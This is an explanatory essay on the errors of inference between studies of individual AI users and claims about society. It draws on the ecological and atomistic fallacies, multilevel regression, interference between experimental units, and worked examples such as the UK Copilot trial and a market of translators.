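# From Studies of AI Users to Claims About Society: Errors of Inference Between Levels

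## Studies of users, claims about society, and the errors between them

Most research on AI assistants measures individuals. Researchers give some people a chatbot, or find people who already use one, and record how fast they work, what they come to believe or how they feel afterwards. Public debate about AI is mostly about society as a whole, including economic growth, elections, the labour market and public health. An error of inference between levels occurs when someone applies a finding about individuals to society, or the reverse, without evidence that it holds there. Sociologists and epidemiologists debated such errors decades before AI assistants existed, and the standard terms for them come from those fields.

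The British government took such a step in June 2025. Some 20,000 civil servants had spent three months using AI tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In the press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, officials converted this into nearly two weeks per person per year, then into a full year's time for 1,130 people, and then into a contribution to "fostering economic growth". The figure of 1,130 roughly checks out. Saving 26 minutes a day for 20,000 people comes to about 8,700 hours, which is what somewhat more than 1,100 full-time staff work in a day. But multiplying the time saved does not show that it contributes to economic growth.

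The Department for Business and Trade is listed as a participant in the UK government's findings report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, and also ran its own assessment. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) again found small time savings on most tasks. It found no evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without the tool had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it. This evidence is thin, since those colleagues were six people in a focus group, and it does not show that productivity stayed the same. But it leaves open whether the time savings raised productivity, which the claims about growth had assumed.

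### What a study estimates

Both exercises were user-level studies, which measure individual people using an AI assistant, or their individual conversations or pieces of work with it. The claim about growth is about a population-level effect, which is the difference AI makes to a whole group, market or country, including the people who do not use it.

An estimand is the exact quantity that researchers want to estimate. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of the effect of quitting social media for one week among all heavy users in the United States. Felton argues that much of the disagreement over social media and teenage mental health comes from people not stating their estimands. Experimenters typically estimate the local effect of one person quitting while her friends keep using social media, whereas critics of social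 media are talking about the global effect of a whole generation adopting it. The experiments can still inform a teenager who is thinking of quitting, or a parent, but they don't settle the argument about a whole generation.

Any claim that AI caused something also depends on what would have happened without it. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, the users themselves guessed how long each task would have taken without Copilot. The analysts sensibly corrected these estimates by counting the time as lost when someone had done a task only because Copilot was available or had thrown the output away.

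A randomised trial supplies the counterfactual more reliably. Researchers assign the assistant at random, so the people with it and the people without it differ, on average, in nothing else. The results of the group without it can then be used to estimate what would have happened to the other group without the assistant. The department's pilot was not a randomised trial. About 70% of the licence holders had volunteered. The other 30% were chosen at random, but only to make the pilot group more representative of the department, and the "control group" came from names that licence holders had put forward.

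### The two fallacies

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups. In the 2004 US presidential election, richer states tended to vote for the Democrat, John Kerry, while the fifteen poorest all went to the Republican, George W. Bush. But Bush won 62% of voters with incomes above $200,000 and 36% of those with incomes of $15,000 or less, so it would be wrong to infer from the state results that rich Americans preferred Kerry. The sociologist W. S. Robinson published the classic demonstration of the fallacy in 1950, using census figures on literacy and birthplace. An AI example would be to infer from the faster growth of firms that use more AI that the workers who use AI are the ones producing more.

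The atomistic fallacy is the reverse error of inferring a relationship among groups, or an effect on a whole population, from what holds for individuals. For example, a commuter who leaves home half an hour early avoids the traffic jam, but if the whole town leaves half an hour early, the jam starts earlier too.

A conclusion reached through either fallacy may still be true. Copilot may well have helped the British economy, but treating the 26 minutes as proof of that would be a fallacy. Much of the trouble comes from wording, because a phrase like "AI raises productivity" does not specify whose. In *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a methods guide for health services research, Lengnick-Hall, Williams and colleagues (2023) tell researchers to state the level of each thing they study, and then to check the wording of their reports for both fallacies.

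### Three kinds of claim about society

Some claims about society are claims about totals. For example, "AI saved the civil service so many hours" is true if the hours that everyone gained and lost add up to that number. A user-level study estimates only the average effect on a user. Calculating the total also requires knowing how many people use the assistant, how heavily they use it, and whether one person's gain is another's loss. An official may draft a long briefing in half the time, but four colleagues may each lose ten minutes reading it, and those minutes will not appear in the official's own diary. The Department for Business and Trade did ask colleagues without licences about "spillover effects" of this sort.

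*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly. Another 9% report that it saves them eight hours a week or more, and they account for over half of all the hours saved. These figures are again people's own estimates. But if the savings are even roughly this uneven, a pilot could easily recruit too many or too few of the workers who save this much time, and multiplying its average by the size of the workforce would then give a badly wrong national total.

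Other claims concern properties that only a collection can have, such as the diversity of a set of short stories. If an assistant nudges every writer towards the same sort of plot, each story might improve while the set grows more uniform. Researchers would have to compare the stories with one another to detect this, because no number of ratings of single stories would reveal it. Lengnick-Hall and colleagues use the established term "configural" for group properties that lie in the pattern of differences among members. They distinguish these from "shared" properties, such as an outlook common to a clinic's staff, which researchers can measure by averaging individual answers if they first show that the staff do share it.

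An election result is also a property of the collection, but here the reason is that it depends on a threshold. Suppose a chatbot moves two voters in every hundred to one candidate. That might change the winner in a district with a one-point margin, but not in one with a twenty-point margin. A persuasion experiment can estimate the size of the shift. To draw any conclusion about the result, researchers also need to know where the persuaded people live, whether they vote, and how the other side's chatbots influenced voters over the same period.

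Other claims are about how AI changes the environment everyone lives in, including people who don't use it. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, compare such harms to pollution, where releases of waste that each do little harm may together do a great deal. Their examples include surveillance, which can make people more guarded in what they say, and disinformation, which can damage trust even among people who never go on social media. Felton adds that once nearly everyone has adopted a technology, institutions adapt to it, and people who abstain have to live with the changes. In hiring, for example, employers might receive so many polished cover letters that they stop reading them, which would also hurt applicants who wrote their own.

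A trial inside a single labour market would be a poor way to detect that last change. Applicants with and without the assistant face the same employers, so when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's, they remove any effect the new practice has on both groups equally. To detect that effect, researchers need to compare whole environments, such as schools, towns or periods with more and less AI, and include non-users.

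Everyday claims often don't distinguish between these kinds. "AI tutors improve education" might mean that test scores rise on average, that the gap between strong and weak pupils narrows, or that universities change what they expect of applicants. A study could confirm any one of these without providing evidence about the other two.

### Evaluating AI at three layers

People who test AI systems for safety met the same problem. At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating AI at three layers: capability (the system and its technical parts), human interaction (the people using it), and systemic impact (the society, economy and natural environment around it). Their worked example is misinformation. Testers can measure how often a model produces false statements, but studies of users are needed to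 find out whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and how clearly the product labels its output. Whether public knowledge suffers also depends on factors such as the norms for sharing information and whether there are institutions that check facts.

The idea came from safety engineering, where testing each component separately had proved inadequate for systems in which software and people interact freely. Weidinger and colleagues stated that user studies offer only "limited insights" into what happens at scale, for two reasons. First, some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and become noticeable only across a population. Detecting them is largely a matter of sample size, so a big enough user study could find them. Second, some effects, such as growing sameness in what people write and create, emerge only when very many people use the same systems.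 A study of isolated users would miss these effects at any sample size.

The layers do not exactly match the distinction between users and populations. In the proposal, for instance, productivity research falls under systemic impact, even though the measurements may come from individual workers. Findings in one layer can also bear on another. A system that works worse for some groups of users may later have unequal effects on those groups in society at large, so a user-level result can be a reasonable warning of societal effects even where it does not measure them.

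In 2023, few safety evaluations covered the outer layers. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations it found concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to December 2023, reviewed more than 200 evaluations in English, and called the shortage the "context gap".

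Later reviews count different things, so they don't show a clear trend to 2026, but their findings are not encouraging. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources. By "social impact" they meant properties such as bias, offensive content and energy use, which can mostly be assessed without knowing how anyone will use the model, and they excluded effects on people and society. Even within those limits, they found that developers' reporting was sparse, and declining on bias and environmental impact. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites a 2025 analysis of 791 evaluation measures that found the same concentration on models and their outputs. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), emerging technical standards also largely address the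 behaviour or reliability of components, and define no outcomes for the wider system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still described human interaction and systemic impact as underassessed, but it relied on a 2023 source for this, so it is weak evidence about the present.

AI's effects on society have begun to receive some attention as a distinct topic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, treat systemic risks as a separate category, with chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, but warn that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the science of AI's effects on society as "emerging" and the topic as "greatly under-emphasized".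 It lists field tests, company data on usage and the analysis of incidents as sources of evidence. One example is an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. These posts are an early signal, but they cannot show how common dependence is because they come only from users who chose to post. The agenda also puts the number of people who do not use generative AI at 6.8 billion, none of whom appear in usage logs.

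By the end of 2026, then, the outermost layer has gained more raw material than routine method. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) outlines a possible method, in which researchers run long field studies at many sites so that they can tell the cumulative effects of AI from the peculiarities of one workplace.

### Ordinary problems of generalising

A study can also fail to support a public claim for reasons unrelated to levels. The Department for Business and Trade's pilot had several such weaknesses. Most participants were volunteers, who may have been keener on AI than their colleagues. Only 32% returned the diary that recorded their time savings. The pilot took place in late 2024, and AI models have improved a lot since. Saving time also doesn't always mean doing more work, even for a single user, who may spend the extra half-hour on a walk.

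These problems have familiar remedies. Researchers can recruit a more representative sample, or give more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. They can repeat the study with a current model and measure finished work instead of minutes. Felton makes a similar separation for social media, where the published experiments differ from the public question in the type of treatment (quitting rather than joining), its duration (weeks rather than years) and its scale. A longer experiment would address the difference in duration but not the difference in scale.

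A useful check is to imagine the user-level study done perfectly, with a random sample of the whole population, the latest model, honest measurements and several years of follow-up, and ask whether the claim about society would then follow. If it would, the original problem was ordinary generalising; if not, the error lies between levels. The commuter who sets off early is an example of an error between levels. Researchers could draw their drivers at random from the entire town and time every journey exactly, but as long as they moved only one driver at a time to an earlier start, they would only learn more precisely from a larger sample how much one driver gains by leaving early.

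## How individual and group relationships come apart in statistics

Relationships among individuals and among groups can differ because people affect one another, as when commuters who all leave early get in one another's way. They can also differ when nobody affects anybody else, because of who lives or works with whom. The best-known example comes from the 1930 US census. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared illiteracy among foreign-born and native-born residents aged ten and over, 97 million people in all. About 1.3 million of the 13.2 million foreign-born residents were illiterate (9.9%), against 2.6 million of the 84.1 million native-born (3.1%). The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.12, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship.

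Robinson then made the same comparison between states. The percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate correlated at −0.53. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were less literate than natives. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data and that the correlation should be −0.46. That is still negative, while the correlation among individuals was positive.

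The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled in states where the native-born were unusually literate. Robinson's tables fit this. In the four census divisions that contained Boston, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, 2.7% of people were illiterate, compared with 5.8% in the rest of the country, which included the South. The South had attracted few immigrants, and its segregated schools had taught many Black children badly or not at all. States with a high percentage of immigrants therefore tended to have good schools, but researchers could infer little from that percentage about whether the immigrants themselves could read.

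Percentages for an area don't show which of its residents are illiterate. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals would be the same whether all of the Black residents were illiterate or none were. The full table shows that 4,000 of them were, or about 5%. Robinson explained that the individual correlation depends on the counts inside such tables, while the correlation between areas depends only on the totals at the edges, which are compatible with many different sets of inside counts.

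Even when a group-level correlation has the same sign as the individual one, its size may be badly off. Being Black and being illiterate correlated at 0.20 among individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the nine census divisions. Averaging over a large area cancels out most of the differences between its residents, so the averages lie closer to a line than the individual data points do. The result also depends on the choice of boundaries, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* (Ross-Driscoll, McElroy and Adler, 2023) advises researchers to choose their areas before the analysis and justify the choice.

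Robinson wrote of "ecological correlations", meaning correlations between groups of people, and never used the phrase "ecological fallacy". In *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, Gelman (2011) quotes Hubert and Wainer, who credit the label to Selvin in 1958 and note that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had made the same point in 1939.

### The slope within groups and the slope between them

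It is easier to see what is going on with slopes than with correlations. Suppose that X is the number of hours a week a worker spends with an AI assistant, Y is the number of reports the worker finishes in a month, and X̄ is the average of X in the worker's firm. A simple model is

Y = a + bX + cX̄ + error

Here b is the difference in output associated with one more hour of a worker's own AI use. The contextual effect, c, is the difference in output associated with working in a firm whose average use is one hour higher, among workers whose own use is the same. The word "effect" is traditional, but in survey data c may be only an association.

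Inside one firm, X̄ is the same for everybody. The term cX̄ is then just part of the constant, and the line through the firm's workers has slope b. To get the line for firms, average both sides of the equation over each firm's workers. The average of X is X̄, so, leaving out the error,

Ȳ = a + bX̄ + cX̄ = a + (b + c)X̄

The slope between firms is b + c, which equals the slope within firms only if c is zero. In 1978, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published this as the rule that grouped data give the individual slope without bias when the group average of X has no relationship with Y among people with the same X. Burstein (1978), in *Assessing Differences Between Grouped and Individual-Level Regression Coefficients*, compared the rule with another method of forecasting the bias and found the rule slightly more accurate.

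Firebaugh wanted to infer individual relationships from group data, but the same algebra applies to inferences from individuals to groups. A user-level study that estimates b gives the relationship among firms only if c is zero. A study inside a single firm cannot show whether c is zero, however many participants it has, because they all share the same firm average X̄, which makes cX̄ part of the constant. Estimating c requires individual data from many firms with different averages.

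Researchers who pool everyone and ignore the firms get a third slope, b + sc, where s is the share of the total variance in X that lies between firms. Since s is between 0 and 1, the pooled slope falls between the other two. Robinson's individual correlation was pooled in this way, because it covered the whole country at once.

An invented example with three firms of three workers shows how the sign can change:

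| Firm | Hours with the assistant (X) | Reports finished (Y) | Average hours | Average reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | 19, 22, 25 | 4 | 22 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 17, 20, 23 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | 15, 18, 21 | 6 | 18 |

In every firm, a worker with three more hours of use finishes three more reports, so b is 1. Across the firms, each extra hour of average use goes with two fewer reports per worker on average, so b + c is −2 and c is −3. Only a tenth of the variance in hours lies between firms, so the pooled slope is 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.7. As in the census, the relationship is positive among individuals, even when all the firms are pooled, and negative among groups.

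In *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) estimated all three coefficients for working hours and job satisfaction in a 2022 Chinese household survey, with occupations as the groups. They measured everything in standard deviations and controlled for income, education and other characteristics. Among people in the same occupation, those who worked one standard deviation more hours were 0.135 standard deviations less satisfied. The contextual coefficient was −0.112, so the slope between occupations was −0.247. Applying the individual figure to whole occupations would have given the right direction but only a little over half the size.

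For the use of a foreign language at work, the individual coefficient was 0.012, the contextual coefficient 0.070 and the coefficient between occupations 0.081 (the first two add up to the third, apart from rounding). A study comparing colleagues in the same occupation would have found almost no relationship with satisfaction, while workers in occupations with more foreign-language use were noticeably more satisfied on average. But the contextual coefficient has a standard error of 0.038, so it could be zero.

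Jiang and colleagues used language models as a measuring instrument, having them infer missing survey answers from a person's other answers. They then checked whether the inferred answers produced the same coefficients as the real answers. For working hours, the coefficients were almost identical. But when the models were given only a worker's occupation and basic demographics, their inferences about differences within occupations correlated with the real answers at less than 0.1 on average.

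Jiang and colleagues also point out a limit of much existing research on AI and jobs, which gives each occupation a single score, such as one for exposure to AI. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so these data contain no information about b. They can support a claim about exposed occupations, but not one about whether more exposed workers within an occupation do better or worse than their colleagues.

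### Where aggregation bias comes from

Aggregation bias is the difference between an individual-level quantity and the matching quantity computed from grouped data. In the model above, the two slopes differ by c. If the group really influences its members, that will produce such a difference, but so will several other things.

Individual and group relationships can differ because groups are made up of different kinds of people. Firms whose staff use AI heavily may also employ younger staff, and if younger people write more reports, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of AI when firm averages are compared. The problem can be worse among firms than among individuals, because age and AI use can be more strongly correlated across firm averages than across individuals. *Multilevel Modeling*, teaching material from the US National Institutes of Health, distinguishes these compositional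 differences, which are sums of what individuals bring with them, from contextual differences, which operate only at the level of the group. If two firms swapped staff, only the compositional differences would move with the people.

Curved relationships can cause aggregation bias too. Suppose each of the first five weekly hours with an assistant adds one report a month, and further hours add nothing. In one firm, everybody uses it for five hours, and average output rises by five reports. In another, half the staff never use it and half use it for twelve hours. Average use there is higher, at six hours, but average output rises by only 2.5 reports. Anyone comparing the two firms' averages would conclude that AI use reduces output, although it doesn't reduce any individual's output.

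Groups may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their members' characteristics. A struggling firm might buy AI licences for everyone in the hope of recovering, and its output would be low because of its existing problems. This is confounding between groups. Neumark (2017) warns in *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* that it is harder to deal with than confounding between individuals, since adjusting for other group averages can make the bias worse. Neumark gives the example of a tongue-in-cheek paper by Messerli that found a strong correlation, across 23 countries, between chocolate consumption per head and the number of Nobel prizewinners. Messerli noted that a common underlying cause might explain the correlation. National wealth is an obvious candidate.

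Researchers might take firms' average AI use from one survey and their average output from another. Li (2025), in *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets*, showed that the estimated slope between groups can shrink when the two surveys sample different people. In a simulation where the true slope was 1.00 and each survey reached 75% of the population, the estimate was 0.73. Li's derivation assumes each group is a random collection of independent individuals, so the groups hardly differ. Firms do differ in how much they use AI, so the shrinkage should be much smaller for them if the samples are decent.

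Simpson's paradox is a related problem, in which a comparison has one result in every group and the opposite result when the groups are pooled. Suppose support staff who use an assistant solve 90 of 100 easy cases and 450 of 900 hard ones, while staff without it solve 720 of 900 easy cases and 40 of 100 hard ones. The assistant's users do better on easy cases (90% against 80%) and on hard cases (50% against 40%), but worse overall (54% against 76%), because they took most of the hard ones. Both comparisons use individual cases, and the reversal comes from pooling them. The three firms in the table are not an instance of Simpson's paradox, since their pooled slope is still positive and the reversal appears only in their averages.

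### What group data alone can show

A researcher who has only group data cannot tell most of these situations apart. Iversen (1973) showed this for yes-or-no variables in *Recovering Individual Data in the Presence of Group and Individual Effects*. Suppose firms have different adoption rates (shares of staff who use AI), but in every firm 60% of users and 40% of non-users meet their targets. Then 40% of staff meet their targets in a firm with no users, 60% do in a firm with only users, and the rates for other firms lie on a straight line between the two.

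Suppose instead that using AI makes no difference to the user, but that everyone in a firm does better when more of the staff use it, with success rates rising from 40% at zero adoption to 60% at full adoption. The firms lie on the same line as before. The slope is entirely an individual effect in the first case and entirely contextual in the second, and any mixture of the two that adds up to 20 points would produce the same line. If the benefit to a user also changes with the adoption rate, the line becomes a curve, and four unknown quantities must be worked out from three estimates. Iversen remarks that more observations or better measurements solve most statistical problems, but not this one. It requires a different kind of data, such as a survey that records both variables for the same people.

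The statistician Leo Goodman offered a partial solution in the 1950s. If the success rates of users and non-users are the same in every group, a regression on group percentages recovers both rates. This assumes there is no contextual effect, and Iversen wanted that assumption to come from a theory of the subject. The data can sometimes refute the assumption, for instance when the regression implies a literacy rate of −10% for some group, but they cannot confirm it. Wakefield (2009) adds in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs* that group data alone do not show whether bias is likely in a particular case, and concludes that the only solution is to add individual data.

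### The debate since Robinson

Robinson concluded that researchers can't use ecological correlations as substitutes for individual ones. The paper listed well-known studies of crime, voting and birth rates that had done so, and assumed that all of them were meant to explain the behaviour of individuals. According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, a test of later techniques for the problem, this warning and the spread of mass surveys together caused research on aggregate data to nearly collapse. Work on better methods has continued in political science, economics and public health, and *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) is a recent example.

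Others objected that the relationship between groups is often the real question. Herbert Menzel replied to Robinson within the year that someone who wants to know about areas should correlate areas. In 1994 the epidemiologist Sharon Schwartz argued in *The fallacy of the ecological fallacy* that the label had led her colleagues to treat individual data as superior by default and to overlook group-level causes of disease. Morgenstern (1995) likewise distinguished group studies meant to learn about individual risks from those meant to learn about the groups' own rates. A health minister deciding on a national programme may need the second kind.

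Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, make a good argument against the belief that individual associations are "intrinsically more truthful", which they call individualistic primacy. People who choose to use an AI assistant may be more ambitious than colleagues who don't, so comparing the two groups will mix up the effect of the tool with the effect of ambition. If some firms got the assistant a year early because of where the supplier had its offices, comparing whole firms might avoid this problem.

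Group comparisons sometimes match the individual relationship. After the Chernobyl accident, studies comparing areas linked radioactive iodine to thyroid cancer, and a large study that followed individuals in Ukraine later confirmed the link. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, used this case to argue that critics should call an inference an ecological fallacy only if the data come from groups, the conclusion is about individuals, and individual data contradict that conclusion. The first two conditions are sensible, and they protect studies that draw no conclusions about individuals from the charge. The third is less convincing because it would excuse bad reasoning whenever the conclusion happened to be right.

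Researchers who study groups often end up giving advice about individuals. Neumark describes an analysis of Israeli districts by Gordon and colleagues, which found lower mortality in districts with more years of education, with correlations of about −0.6 to −0.7. They mentioned the ecological fallacy as a limitation, then recommended raising the population's level of education. This assumes that the people who died were the less educated ones. Neumark grants that this is a reasonable guess, but the district figures cannot show whether it is true.

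In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed Robinson's 1930 census data with a multilevel model, which estimates each person's odds of being illiterate while allowing the states to differ. They also included whether each state had Jim Crow laws that segregated education, which Robinson had left out. Differences in the states' racial and immigrant make-up did not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. The segregation laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, most of all among Black residents. The individual associations of illiteracy with race and birthplace became considerably weaker once the model accounted for the states.

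Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should worry about an "individualistic fallacy" as well as the ecological one. The term overlaps with the atomistic fallacy, but they also questioned the individual-level figures themselves. Robinson's correlation of 0.20 between race and illiteracy was measured across individuals, but it was partly a result of state legislation. They also argued that Robinson's paper owed some of its success to the fashion after the Second World War for explaining society through individuals alone. Diez Roux (1998), in *Bringing context back into epidemiology*, had found the same focus on individuals in much of the health research of the 1990s. Similarly, if a study measures the average benefit to AI users in workplaces with careful managers and plenty of training, the result may partly reflect those workplaces.

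The reanalysis appeared with a reprint of Robinson's paper and commentaries by Firebaugh and the epidemiologist J. Michael Oakes. Subramanian and colleagues defended their historical approach in a *Response*. Wakefield, who reviewed the exchange, thought Robinson's basic message still held, and that group data can be used to estimate individual associations only in very rare situations. Robinson was right that the averages were a poor guide to individuals, which is compatible with Subramanian and colleagues' point, also correct, that individual data that omitted people's states could not adequately explain the causes of illiteracy.

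### When a contextual effect is a cause

Multilevel models can estimate c, but a contextual coefficient may still not be a causal effect. In the table of three firms, c was −3, and the nine data points fit two different explanations. Heavy AI use may produce many drafts that everyone in a firm has to check, so that each worker's output falls as colleagues use it more. Or firm C may write harder reports, and its staff turned to AI for that reason. If everyone in firm A used the assistant for two more hours a week, average output would fall from 22 reports to 18, the same as in firm C, under the first explanation, but rise to 24 under the second.

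Greenland (2002), in *A review of multilevel theory for ecologic analyses*, showed that the difficulty also affects researchers who care only about contextual effects. Suppose AI helps each user more in some firms because the work there suits it, and those firms also adopt more of it. A researcher who compares firm averages will then mistake a difference in individual benefits for an effect of widespread adoption. Menzel's reply to Robinson is therefore enough for describing how groups differ, but not for predicting what would happen if a group changed.

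Poor measurement can produce a contextual coefficient even when the firm has no influence. If workers misremember how many hours they used the assistant, their errors largely cancel in a firm's average but not in the individual figures. The estimated slope within firms is then too small, the slope between firms is roughly right, and the difference between them looks like an influence of the firm. This problem can affect research on AI at work, where hours of use are often people's own estimates.

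Firebaugh, whom Neumark quotes, thought that a group was most likely to affect its members if they interact and share experiences, as in a neighbourhood, and less likely if the group is just an area drawn for a census. By that standard, average AI use is more likely to affect individuals in a team whose members review one another's work than in the group of everyone aged 30 to 39. This is a reason to look for an effect in the team, but it doesn't show that there is one.

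Oakes took the most sceptical position, arguing in a 2004 paper that observational data cannot identify an independent effect of a neighbourhood on health, because the people in rich and poor neighbourhoods differ too much for any model to make them comparable. His preferred remedy was to randomise whole communities. Diez Roux (2004), in *Estimating neighborhood health effects*, agreed that the evidence was limited and had many methodological problems, but treated these as challenges for the field to work on.

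## What a trial on individual users estimates when people affect one another

A randomised trial avoids most of the obstacles that Oakes saw in survey data, because chance decides who receives the AI assistant. But the usual analysis of a trial assumes that one person's treatment does not change anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference, or spillover. When it occurs, a trial that correctly estimates the effect of AI on a single user can still mislead us about what happens when everybody uses it.

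### Outcomes that depend on everyone's treatment

In the standard theory, a freelance translator i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), what she would earn with the assistant, and Yᵢ(0), what she would earn without it. The assistant's effect on her is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, so a trial compares group averages instead.

This notation rules out interference, because it makes her earnings depend only on her own treatment. The statistician David Cox stated the assumption in 1958, and Donald Rubin later made it part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA). If her competitors' tools also affect her earnings, Yᵢ(1) has no single value. She may earn one amount if she is the only translator in town with an assistant and another if all her rivals have one. Her potential outcomes must then be written in terms of everybody's treatment. For ten translators there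 are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of treatments, and each translator has a potential outcome for each list.

Felton picks two comparisons out of this multitude. In the formulas below, the first number in each bracket is person i's own treatment, and the numbers after it are everyone else's:

Local effect = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1, 0…0) − Yᵢ(0, 0…0)]

Global effect = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1, 1…1) − Yᵢ(0, 0…0)]

The local effect is the average effect of treating one person while nobody else is treated. The global effect is the average effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one. Both subtract the same baseline, so the difference between them is simple:

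Global − local = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1, 1…1) − Yᵢ(1, 0…0)]

This is the average change in a user's outcome when everybody else becomes a user too. If it is zero, the local effect equals the global effect.

A trial of AI use can no longer take a world without AI assistants as its baseline, since Lazer and colleagues' survey implies that about 45% of American workers already use AI regularly. A small trial run today therefore estimates the effect of adding one more user at the present adoption rate, which may differ from the effect of being the first user.

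### A worked example

Suppose that a translator's weekly earnings, in hundreds of dollars, follow the formula

outcome = a + βz + γp

Here z is 1 if she uses the assistant and 0 if she doesn't, and p is the adoption rate, the share of all translators who use it. The formula has the same form as the earlier model of workers and firms, except that β and γ are assumed to be causal effects. Let a be 10, β be +2 and γ be −3. β is positive because the assistant lets a translator take on more work, and γ is negative because widespread use lowers the price of a translation for everyone.

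| Adoption rate | A user earns | A non-user earns | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (apart from one user) | 12 | 10 | +2 | 10 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 8.5 | +2 | 9.5 |
| 100% (apart from one non-user) | 9 | 7 | +2 | 9 |

A perfect trial on individual users estimates that the assistant raises a translator's earnings by 2, yet average earnings fall by 1 when every translator uses it. Each translator earns more by using the assistant, whatever the others do, but all of them would earn more if nobody used it than if everyone did.

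Making the trial bigger does not help. Suppose researchers randomise half of all the translators in the country to use the assistant and the other half to go without it. Users then earn 10.5, non-users earn 8.5, and the trial again gives an estimate of +2. Both groups face the same adoption rate, so the term γp equals −1.5 for each and cancels when the researchers subtract one average from the other. The control group earns 8.5 instead of 10, but researchers cannot see this loss because the trial includes no translators from a country without AI. To estimate γ, they need several separate markets with different adoption rates, just as estimating the contextual coefficient required firms with different averages.

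In an online marketplace, the treated group's gain can come entirely from the untreated group's loss. *Challenges in Statistics*, a 2025 paper on open problems in causal inference, gives the example of Airbnb, where an experiment on properties may lead customers to switch from untreated properties to treated ones without renting any more than before. Suppose 100 hosts share 1,000 bookings a month, ten each. Half of them get an AI tool that writes better descriptions, and afterwards they average twelve bookings while the others average eight. The trial's estimate is a gain of four bookings per host, but if all 100 hosts get the tool, they are back to ten each. In the formula, β is +4 and γ is −4.

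### The same distinction in medicine and economics

Epidemiologists faced this problem early, because infections pass from person to person. In the main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, which gives an efficacy of 95%. Because both groups were exposed to the same epidemic, that figure leaves out any protection vaccinated people give others by infecting fewer of them.

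Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a family of effects for such cases in 2008. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, explains the population-level ones with two populations: in A some people get the vaccine, and in B nobody does. The translators can stand in for the patients, with 50% adoption in A and none in B:

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users in A with non-users in A | 10.5 − 8.5 = +2 |
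| Indirect | Non-users in A with non-users in B | 8.5 − 10 = −1.5 |
| Total | Users in A with non-users in B | 10.5 − 10 = +0.5 |
| Overall | Everyone in A with everyone in B | 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. A trial inside population A can estimate only the direct effect, and the other three require population B. Felton's local effect is a direct effect in a population where nobody else is treated. The global effect is the overall effect when adoption is 100% in A and zero in B. (Felton relies here on slightly later definitions than those of 2008.)

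In economics, spillovers often travel through prices. A partial-equilibrium analysis holds prices and wages fixed, while a general-equilibrium analysis lets them adjust. In 1963 H. Gregg Lewis distinguished the effect of union membership on one worker's wage from the effect of unionising an industry. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998) simulated a $500 increase in college tuition subsidies in a model of the US economy of the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3% with wages fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust. More graduates meant lower pay for graduates, and because students in the model foresaw this, most of the extra students the subsidy would have attracted did not enrol. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that students did not foresee the fall in pay, the short-run increase was much closer to 5.3%, so a study of the first few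 years might have missed the effect of wage adjustment.

The policy also affected people whose education it did not change, so a study would have had no unaffected comparison group. In a simulation with a $5,000 subsidy, people who would have skipped college either way gained about $9,500 in lifetime earnings because their skills became scarcer. Graduates who would have gone anyway lost about $7,700. Both figures exclude the subsidy and the higher taxes that paid for it.

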